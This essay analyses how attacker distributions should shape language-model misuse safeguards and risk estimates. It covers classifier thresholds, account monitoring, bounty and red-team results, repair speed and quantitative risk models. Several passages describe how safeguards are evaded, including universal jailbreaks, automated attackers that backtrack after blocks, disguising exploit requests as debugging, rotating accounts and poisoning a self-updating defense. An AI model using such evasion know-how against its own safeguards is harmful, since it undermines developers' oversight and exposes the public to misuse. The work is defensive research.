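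Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors, considers it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier whose defense lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The defended version does better overall only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers using the kind of attack tested.

In general, if a defense costs $c$ on ordinary inputs and saves $g$ on attacked ones, it pays when the attacked share is larger than

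$$r^*=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For example, a defense that loses 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 39 under attack breaks even when 7.1% of inputs are attacks. If a better attack reduces the gain to 10 points, the break-even share rises to 23%. The defender therefore needs an adaptive test to measure the gain $g$, and an estimate of how many inputs come from real attackers to judge whether their share exceeds the break-even share $r^*$.

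Several facts about a deployment affect how many attackers will come close to the worst case, and how much damage they can do:

| Fact about the deployment | More weight on the worst case | Less weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the defense | Anyone can download it | It runs on the defender's servers |
| Feedback | Attackers see each verdict at once and can retry freely | Verdicts arrive late and failures lead to bans |
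| Copying | One method works for everyone | Each attacker has to find his own |
| Repairs | The defender can't change copies already in use | She can block a new method within hours |
| Cost of adapting | Low compared with the gain | High compared with the gain |
| Harm | A single success can be disastrous | Harm builds up from many small successes |

The last row can outweigh the others. In the example with 3 and 39 points, suppose each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input. The saving $g$ is then 3,900 instead of 39, and the defense is worth using if at least one input in 1,300 comes from an attacker who can adapt.

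## Where can attacker distributions guide the design of language-model safeguards?

Safeguards are measures that make a language model harder to misuse, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can use safeguards to influence how much attackers learn from each attempt, how often they can retry and what consequences they face if they fail.

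The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a UK government body that tests AI models, sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards prevent attackers from accessing the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as attacks change.

### The layers of a current system

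The innermost layer is the model's own training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Separate models, called classifiers, check the model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model generate examples of both, and used these to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. The second classifier updates its score as the answer is generated, so it can stop the answer before it is complete.

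*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that evaluates each answer together with its request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computation, a simple "probe" first screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and sends only the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a full classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released that June, describes the same two stages for its cybersecurity safeguards.

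Other layers deal with accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, reports the worst to the police, pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic has some of these layers. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. It also gives vetted organizations access to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

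For a hosted model, an attacker's position at each layer is roughly this:

| Layer | What he can learn | How often he can retry | What failure costs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Which requests the model declines | As often as his account allows | One wasted request |
| Input and output classifiers | Whether they blocked him, but not how narrowly | As often as his account allows | A record of the attempt |
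| Account monitoring | Little until the company acts | Until the company suspends him | Closer scrutiny of his other requests |
| Bans and identity checks | That he has lost the account, perhaps not why | Once per identity | A new identity, possibly a police report |
| Verified access | What evidence the company wants | A few applications | Time, and exposure of who he is |
| Repair after a breach | That his method no longer works | Once he has a new method | The work he put into the old one |

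The company can choose how much feedback its safeguards give. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. One safeguard, against using Fable 5 to speed up frontier AI development, originally worked without any notice. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote the day after the launch that he believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such a silent intervention. A day later, Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to another model. Silence makes it harder for attackers to tell whether a change to their request helped. But legitimate users also can't tell when they have triggered the safeguard by mistake, so the company hears about fewer false positives.

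If the company releases the model's weights, the trained refusals are the only safeguard that remains. Nobody monitors or repairs the private copies, and a user can test the refusals as often as he likes or alter the weights. The company can still use its beliefs about attackers when deciding whether to release the weights.

### Which harms and which attackers come first

Sharma and colleagues planned for non-experts who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A non-expert needs help with most of the steps and can't check the answers, so the team concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a field. An expert who lacks one step might need only a jailbreak that works on one question. A test that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore more reassuring about non-experts than about experts.

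Anthropic had changed its view of the likely attackers by the time it launched Fable 5. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic says it no longer trusted this approach because well-resourced actors might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

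Beliefs about attackers' budgets can also guide decisions. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer who buys jailbreaks on the black market when their price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend.

### Setting a threshold

The break-even rule for a whole defense also applies to a single request. If answering a misuser does harm $H$ and blocking a legitimate user does harm $C$, the developer should block a request when the probability that it comes from a misuser is above $C/(C+H)$.

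If $H$ is 10,000 times $C$, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the share of misusers is 1 in 1,000 among people who ask for code that exploits a software flaw, 1 in 20,000 among those who ask for help scanning public systems, and 1 in a million among those who ask for help debugging. The developer should block only the first kind of request.

Now suppose a blocked user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, which cuts $C$ to a fifth of its previous value. If the weaker model gives misusers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, this reduction lowers the threshold to about 1 in 50,000, and the developer should block scanning as well.

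The shares have to allow for how misusers respond to the threshold, for example by making requests for exploit code look like debugging. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so if the margin is wide, they unlock requests within it rather than the most dangerous help.

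The margin causes false alarms for legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, though the system still blocked requests in fields such as virology and toxicology. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so the developer has to improve the classifier to reduce false alarms without letting more misuse through.

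### Whom to verify

Some requests that professionals make routinely are dangerous when other people make them. Anthropic includes exploit development among these and expects to block it in Fable 5 until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

A check on identity and employment changes $p$. Suppose 99% of legitimate applicants pass it and 1% of misusers do. If 1 in 1,000 people asking for exploit code is a misuser, the share among those who pass is about 1 in 99,000, which is below both thresholds in the example. Verification is most useful for groups like this one, where the unverified share is above the threshold and many legitimate users need the help, and is unnecessary for people who only want debugging.

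The 1% figure is the weak point because it has to hold for misusers who are trying to pass the check, including any who use someone else's credentials. The developer can't get this figure from records of past applicants and has to test the check directly.

### Reading a series of requests

A harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found such requests much harder to classify one at a time than ordinary jailbreaks. They propose "stateful" defenses, which keep a record of each user's requests and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

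An attacker distribution is well suited to weighing this evidence. Suppose that out of every 10,000 accounts, 1 belongs to a misuser, 100 belong to security professionals and the rest belong to ordinary users. A classifier flags 30% of the misuser's requests, 10% of a professional's and 0.1% of an ordinary user's. If it flags $k$ of an account's first ten requests, the odds of a misuser against a professional are

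$$\frac{1}{100}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{10-k}.$$

The first factor is the prior odds. Each flagged request triples the odds, and each unflagged one lowers them by about a fifth. With ordinary users included, the probabilities are:

| Flagged requests out of ten | Misuser | Security professional | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
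| 2 | 1.2% | 96.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 15% | 85% | almost 0% |
| 6 | 73% | 27% | almost 0% |

After four flags, the developer might ask the user to verify their identity, and after six, she might suspend the account until someone has reviewed it. The distribution has to cover legitimate users as carefully as attackers. If she had left professionals out of the model, she would have calculated a probability of misuse above 99.99% after four flags, and most of the users she banned would have been professionals.

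The calculation treats requests as independent, given the type of user. But a professional may send ten versions of one question about the same piece of code, and four flags on those requests are then hardly more evidence than one. The developer can correct for this by counting related requests together.

A misuser can also adapt to the monitoring. If the classifier flags him no more often than it flags professionals, both ratios in the formula become 1, and the odds stay at 1 in 100 however long the developer watches. The monitoring may still be worthwhile, because he has to limit his misuse to avoid extra flags. Account monitoring also relies on each person using one account. Brown and colleagues recognize that attackers may rotate accounts, so its strength depends on how hard it is to get another one.

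### What only testing can show

An attacker distribution can represent how many people will look for a jailbreak and how long they will keep looking, but not how long the classifier will withstand them, which depends on the classifier itself.

In the 2025 study, a version of Claude with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had held out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. This test was static. For an adaptive test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later system, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These results therefore don't show that one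 system both withstood the adaptive test and kept refusals of harmless requests low.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the adaptive test on four systems, using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the usual detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
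|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust, but a count of one vulnerability is weak evidence for that ranking. Even at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of progress, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. Cunningham and colleagues also present the refusal rate as falling from 0.38% to 0.05%, although their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

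No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

Test results for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also varied widely depending on who ran the tests. A public bounty on nearly the same safeguards, attached to another model, drew about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one. The UK institute's testers found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. About two days later, they had extended it to work sometimes for several steps of a longer task, though not reliably for a whole one.

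The bounty and the institute's tests aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic didn't let bounty participants automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute also describes its results as interim and warns against using the hours it reports to measure relative robustness. Still, a developer who based her attacker distribution on the bounty would expect one narrow success per 500 hours. That estimate might be accurate for attackers similar to the bounty participants but badly wrong for the institute's staff.

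Anthropic also built an automated attacker that can backtrack when blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% and 73% with two earlier models under their default safeguards. Because Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its internal automated attackers, the 5% figure may overstate how well the safeguards work.

Bounty participants could only send requests, so their tests were adaptive but not white-box. A developer can run a tougher test by giving its own staff the classifiers' weights and scores. This would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights and scores private.

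Beliefs about attackers help specify a test. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which threat actors their safeguards should stop, to involve third parties, and to reassess the safeguards regularly after release. Clymer and colleagues require testers who are more competent, on average, than the novices in their threat model.

They also recommend testing bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main team keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost them, and a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer then adds that time to the main team's total for each ban it would have received.

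### Repairing a breach

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" to catch before attackers use them at scale. This makes the speed of repair part of the defense. If an attacker needs $T_a$ days to find a working method and the developer needs $T_r$ days to notice and block it, he has a working method for a share

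$$\frac{T_r}{T_r+T_a}$$

of the time. One of Fable 5's outside testers, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. Against an attacker who takes that long each time, a developer who repairs within a day leaves him a working method 17% of the time. If she takes 30 days, he has one 86% of the time. The days before she notices count too, and a careful attacker can make those the longest part.

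Fable 5 needed such a repair within weeks. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access. On June 30, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. This static result shows that the repair worked against one known technique, but not how long an attacker would take to find a variation.

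Developers can also use beliefs about attackers to set priorities for language-model safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models already available to people identified the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak technique gave attackers little they didn't have. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they take to use and how easily an attacker could obtain them. All four ratings require judgments about attackers' skills and alternatives.

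### Can attackers manipulate a defense that learns?

A defense can also update itself. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to read the record of each finished task. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a general rule describing the warning signs and the right response. On later tasks, it adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions without changing the model's weights.

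Le and colleagues tested this against an automated attacker that refines its requests after each response. On one open-weight model, the attacker succeeded 50% of the time without a defense, 35.2% with the best competing defense and 7.8% with the learning defense. The learning defense's advantage over the best competitor was much smaller on two other models (8.5% against 10.1%, and 10.5% against 13.9%). The attacker could only query the system, so these results don't cover an attacker who reads the current rules before each attempt. The system also learns only from harm that the judge detects, and in these experiments the judge was the same underlying model as the one it judged.

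Learning gives attackers a new target, because their behavior now changes the defense. In the account update, suppose a professional sends 50 requests without triggering a flag, and then a thief takes over the account and triggers ten flags in a row. The 50 harmless requests have lowered the odds of misuse by a factor of almost 290,000, so even after the ten flags the formula gives a probability of misuse of only 0.2%. The error comes from assuming that an account never changes type. If the developer keeps the probability from falling below the original 1 in 100, the same ten flags raise it to 99.8%.

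Attackers might also make a defense too strict by sending many harmful requests that closely resemble ordinary work. A system that learns from these requests may start blocking the ordinary work too. Le and colleagues cite research in which false records planted in the memory of self-improving agents compromised the agents across later sessions. If updates could only tighten the safeguards, attackers couldn't teach the system to trust them, but they could more easily get it to block ordinary work.

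A developer can limit both problems by capping any one account's influence on the shared rules. Before adopting an update, she can also test it on a fixed set of legitimate requests and have testers attack the updated system.

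## How should attacker distributions enter estimates of risk reduction?

A developer who has tested her safeguards knows how often her testers got through. To work out how much harm the safeguards prevent, she must also estimate who else will try to get through, how hard they will try and what they will do with the answers. These estimates make up an attacker distribution, and if it is wrong, even an excellent test result can lead to a badly wrong estimate of harm.

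### The terms of the sum

Expected harm in a year is a sum over attacker types:

$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid s]=\sum_l n_l(s)\;p_l(s,e_l)\;h_l(s).$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of attempts by attackers of type $l$, $p_l$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds against safeguard $s$ when the attacker spends effort $e_l$, and $h_l$ is the average extra harm that results from a success. An attempt succeeds when the attacker gets the help he wanted, so the average includes people who get a correct answer and then fail in the laboratory.

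The developer can measure $p_l$ most directly, by having people attack the safeguard. She can estimate $n_l$ from expert judgement and incident records, though the records underrepresent skilled misusers, who are harder to catch. She can estimate $h_l$ from past losses and studies of how much the model helps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to evaluate misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming (attacks by hired testers) and human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Uplift trials mainly help estimate $h_l$, and red-teaming mainly helps estimate $p_l$.

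Harm per success can differ enormously between attacker types. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. It finds no single technical bottleneck and concludes that the main limit is probably the attackers' operational capacity. The same answer from a language model would therefore be far more useful to a large, organized group than to a novice.

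A safeguard is meant to lower $p_l$, but it can change the other terms too. Bans may discourage attempts, and a partly blocked answer may do less harm than a full one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, warns that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model. Suppose 1,000 novices would succeed 80% of the time without safeguards, and a safeguard cuts this to 2%. The company would measure a 97.5% reduction on its own model. But if half of the 980 who fail switch to an unguarded model and succeed there 80% of the time, total successes fall by only about half, from 800 to 412.

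### A safeguard that scores 2%

The next example leaves out switching and adds some skilled attackers. Each year, novices make 1,000 attempts and skilled attackers make 20. Without safeguards, 80% of each group's attempts succeed. A successful attempt does 1 unit of harm if made by a novice and 100 if made by a skilled attacker. In a static test, 2% of attacks get past the safeguards.

| What the developer assumes | Harm from novices | Harm from skilled attackers | Total | Reduction |
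|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | |
| Everyone succeeds 2% of the time | 20 | 40 | 60 | 97.5% |
| Skilled attackers adapt and succeed 60% of the time | 20 | 1,200 | 1,220 | 49% |
| Novices also succeed 60% of the time for one month | 68 | 1,200 | 1,268 | 47% |

The skilled attackers make 2% of the attempts, but once they adapt they cause 98% of the remaining harm. Halving the static score to 1% would then reduce total harm only from 1,220 to 1,210.

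In the last row, a skilled attacker publishes his method, and novices use it until the developer repairs the safeguard a month later. This lowers the risk reduction by only two percentage points, because a month is short and each novice does little harm. If the developer never repaired the safeguard, the risk reduction would be 25%. The row also assumes that publication attracts no new attackers. If three times as many novices tried during that month, the risk reduction would be 43%.

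### Why attackers succeed together

People who misuse a hosted model all face the same safeguard. A method that works for one will often work for others, who can copy it, so their successes are correlated.

Suppose 2% is the correct long-run average success rate for the 1,000 novices. If they succeed independently, the developer can expect about 20 successes a year, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30. But the same average could come from a safeguard that stops every novice in 29 years out of 30, if a public jailbreak lets 60% of them through in the other year. She would then see no successes in most years and about 600 in the bad one.

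If harm is proportional to the number of successful attacks and the probabilities are right, expected harm is the same in both cases, because correlation doesn't change the average number of successes. But correlation makes the probabilities much easier to get wrong. A developer who tests the second safeguard in an ordinary year measures an attack success rate of 0% instead of 2%, and hiring more testers that year won't correct the error. If harm grows faster than the number of successes, for example because hospitals can cope with 20 incidents but not 600, expected harm is higher in the correlated case.

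Safeguard layers can fail together too. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Some layers also contribute little. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that most of the safeguards it tested one at a time barely lowered attack success, while a separate guard model lowered it a great deal.

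Success can also be correlated across the steps of a single attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, half of attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate for a step is 50%. Multiplying that average across four steps gives a 6% chance of completing the attack, but 33% of attackers would complete it, nearly all of them skilled. The developer can avoid this error by multiplying within each attacker type before averaging over types.

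Repeated attempts raise the same issue. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attempts that each use a new random request from repeated attempts at one request, where a difficult request can keep failing however many times the attacker tries it.

### A safety case for novices

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that safeguards prevent people who would misuse a capable model from getting its help.

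The example by Clymer and colleagues is of the second kind, and it includes a formula for turning red-team results into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year $a$, the damage per success $D$, and a distribution $f_T$ of how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt. They use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate $p(t)$, the chance of success after time $t$. Annual risk is then

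$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The red team measures $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ harmful requests past the safeguards. If a novice without safeguards in his way makes $Q$ requests a day, the curves with and without safeguards satisfy

$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{without}}(r/Q).$$

The safeguards delay the novice but don't otherwise change his progress. Suppose he needs 100 answers, at two a day, for a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 50 days. If evading them takes another 150 days, he reaches the same point on day 200. If 40% of novices would persist for 50 days but only 5% for 200, the number who get that far falls by 87.5%. The whole reduction comes from people giving up, so it depends on the experts' guess about novices' patience as much as on the red team's results.

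Clymer and colleagues also adjust for a difference between testers and novices. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to get answers to every test question at once. In their example, a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, and the developer may have blocked the method by the next day. So during the test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

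The formula covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. For everyone else, the safety case relies on a separate claim, which experts have to judge, that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way. That claim may be true of a model that teaches expert attackers nothing, but it would be false in the worked case above, where the formula would leave out 1,200 of the 1,220 units of harm.

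Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts, but they also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless against everyone. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the model's help. The developer has promised to respond within one month, which is soon enough. They point out that a month would be too long if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers.

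### Models of cyber risk

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has produced more detailed models, but these leave out safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They start from estimates for a world without useful AI, then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

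For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. One scenario can need 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds.

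In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be too low.

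Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every factor thousands of times and records the resulting harm. They also checked how much knowing one factor would reduce the uncertainty in the result. All four factors contributed to that uncertainty to a similar degree, and better red-teaming would improve the estimate of only one of them.

These risk models use no red-team results. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that red-teaming is expensive, applies to only one AI model and soon goes out of date, while reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust statistics. They rely instead on benchmarks, which measure what an AI model can do but not how hard it is to misuse. The cyber scenarios therefore assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues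 justify this assumption on the grounds that even frontier models remain open to jailbreaks, and suggest that later versions of the risk models could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets access.

That probability should differ between attacker types. In the worked case, the safeguards leave novices with 2.5% of their original success rate and skilled attackers with 75% of theirs. Applying the static test's 2.5% multiplier to both groups would again give the 97.5% estimate of risk reduction.

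*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses separate multipliers. It divides cyberattackers into five tiers by skill and estimates the extra harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview under different kinds of access.

| Access | Share of harm left, least skilled tier | Share left, middle tier | Share left, most skilled tier | Extra harm per year |
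|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the public | 100% | 100% | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | 60% | 55% | 45% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues assumed these shares without citing sources, and describe them as targets for audits to check. The row for safety filters looks backwards, because in it filters work best against the most skilled attackers. If filters instead did nothing against the middle tier, which includes groups that attack large companies with ransomware, extra harm would be about $47.4 billion, and the filters would prevent 30% of the harm from open access instead of 42%.

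The row for vetted users is even more sensitive. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, loosely based on a figure in California's AI safety law. Staying below it requires cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Vetting appears to achieve this easily, but the total would pass $1 billion if the middle tier kept 5% of its exposure instead of 0.9%. Whether vetting is enough thus depends on how many ransomware groups can pose as legitimate customers, which the estimate does not measure.

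### Effort instead of a single success rate

A static test gives one point on a curve. If a tester has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, the chance that he has found one by hour $t$ is

$$p(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A 2% chance of success in the first hour then grows to 60% after about 45 hours, so the two success rates in the worked case could describe the same safeguard attacked for different lengths of time.

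A test that finds no successful attacks needs the same treatment. If testers spend 1,000 hours without a success, the 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is about 0.003 per hour. At that limit, an attacker who works for 300 hours has a 59% chance of succeeding. The actual rate may rise as the attacker learns or fall as he runs out of ideas, so the developer needs to record when each success came, as the red team in Clymer and colleagues' example does.

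Some recent evaluations report how much effort an attack takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, or a statistical lower bound on that cost if testers found none. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against the attacker's computing effort and finds that models with similar success rates can take different amounts of computation to break. A developer comparing two safeguards needs to test each with attacks designed for it. *RATION* (2026), which tests a defense for AI agents, optimized its adaptive attacks only against its own defense and acknowledges that it may therefore understate how vulnerable the alternatives are.

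With such a curve, the attacker distribution only has to say how much effort each type will spend.

### More than one prior

The developer in the worked case doesn't know that there are 20 skilled attempts a year or that 60% of them succeed. She can try every distribution she considers reasonable and see how much the estimated risk reduction changes. Suppose there could be between 5 and 50 skilled attempts a year, with success rates between 20% and 80%. The table gives the reduction in total harm, with novices at 2% throughout.

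| Skilled attempts per year | 20% succeed | 60% succeed | 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 65% |
| 20 | 83% | 49% | 33% |
| 50 | 79% | 37% | 16% |

If she needs the safeguards to prevent at least half of the harm, they pass under some of these priors and fail under others, and averaging the priors into one number would hide that. The table also shows what to find out next. If skilled attackers succeed only 20% of the time, the safeguards pass in every row, however many such attackers there are. An adaptive test by skilled people could show whether the success rate is that low. A better count of skilled attackers would be enough to decide whether the safeguards pass, but only if the count turned out to be low.

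A percentage reduction can mislead when the number of attackers is uncertain. The 79% reduction in the bottom row leaves 1,020 units of harm, more than the 420 left by the 65% reduction in the top row. For a decision about whether to release a model at all, the remaining harm matters more than the share prevented.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a range of this kind. It lists the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside the median of the reviewers' answers for each, so a reader can run the calculation with either set of beliefs.

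The developer should also give a worst case next to the average, and say what it includes. In the worked example, the expected harm is 1,268 units with a one-month leak, 1,800 if everyone succeeds 60% of the time all year, and 2,400 if the safeguards fail completely. None of these figures depends on how likely its scenario is, so someone who thinks a year-long failure is very unlikely can still ask whether society could bear it.

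### Learning from incidents

Estimates should change after deployment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that can combine different kinds of evidence and update as more arrives. One variable could represent whether a universal jailbreak is in circulation, with every attacker type's chance of success depending on it. A single confirmed jailbreak would then raise the estimates for all types, which is appropriate if their successes are correlated.

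How much the developer should change her estimate after an incident, or after a period without one, depends on what share of incidents she would notice. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that skilled attackers succeed 10% of the time and a 20% chance that they succeed 60% of the time. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. For simplicity, we can treat the number she detects as a Poisson count, the usual model for independent rare events.

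| What she detects in a year | Probability of the 60% rate, if she notices one success in four | If she notices one in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 17% |
| Three successes | 82% | 98% |

A year without detected incidents is good evidence that few attacks succeeded if the developer notices a quarter of successful attacks, but almost no evidence if she notices only one in fifty. She therefore has to estimate her detection rate before she can be reassured by their absence.

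### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Researchers who produce these estimates often warn against relying on them. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their nine experts varied widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty, and one seems to have overlooked the baseline figure and answered with a number a third as large.

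Attackers and defenders also react to each other. In the discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader asks whether attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and whether defenders would improve their defenses after heavy losses. A respondent accepts both points but doubts that asking experts for the total risk directly would work better, since they would have to account for all of this in their heads.

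Risk is hardest to estimate for biological weapons. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) uses simulation to estimate expected casualties, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put a number on biological risk. They argue that cyber estimates can be corrected using breach reports and similar data, whereas sophisticated modern biological attacks are too rare to provide outcomes for checking a model. Interviewing more experts would refine the estimates but would not test them against real attacks.

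The best reply to the objection is that a developer who leaves out the numbers is still making an estimate. If she releases a model because its safeguards "significantly reduce" misuse, she has assumed something about how many skilled attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody can see what she assumed. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can fail visibly. If it predicts ten times the usual damage and losses don't rise, someone will know to look for the mistake. They also planted three false probabilities among twelve they sent to an expert for review, and he objected to all three. This was a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data, but a false "significantly" would have been much harder to catch.

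Imprecise estimates are enough to answer some questions. Anterola and colleagues base their figures on the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Given their other assumptions, open public access to the model they consider adds at least $13 billion of harm across that range, well above their $1 billion benchmark. To stay below the benchmark, safeguards could leave about 7% of the exposure if the total cost is $100 billion, but only 0.7% if it is $1 trillion. That range is too wide to certify any particular safeguard.

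In expert surveys, too, some questions are easier to answer than others. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available. GovAI considers this enough reason for companies to test for the capability, despite the small sample and patchy evidence. But the experts disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

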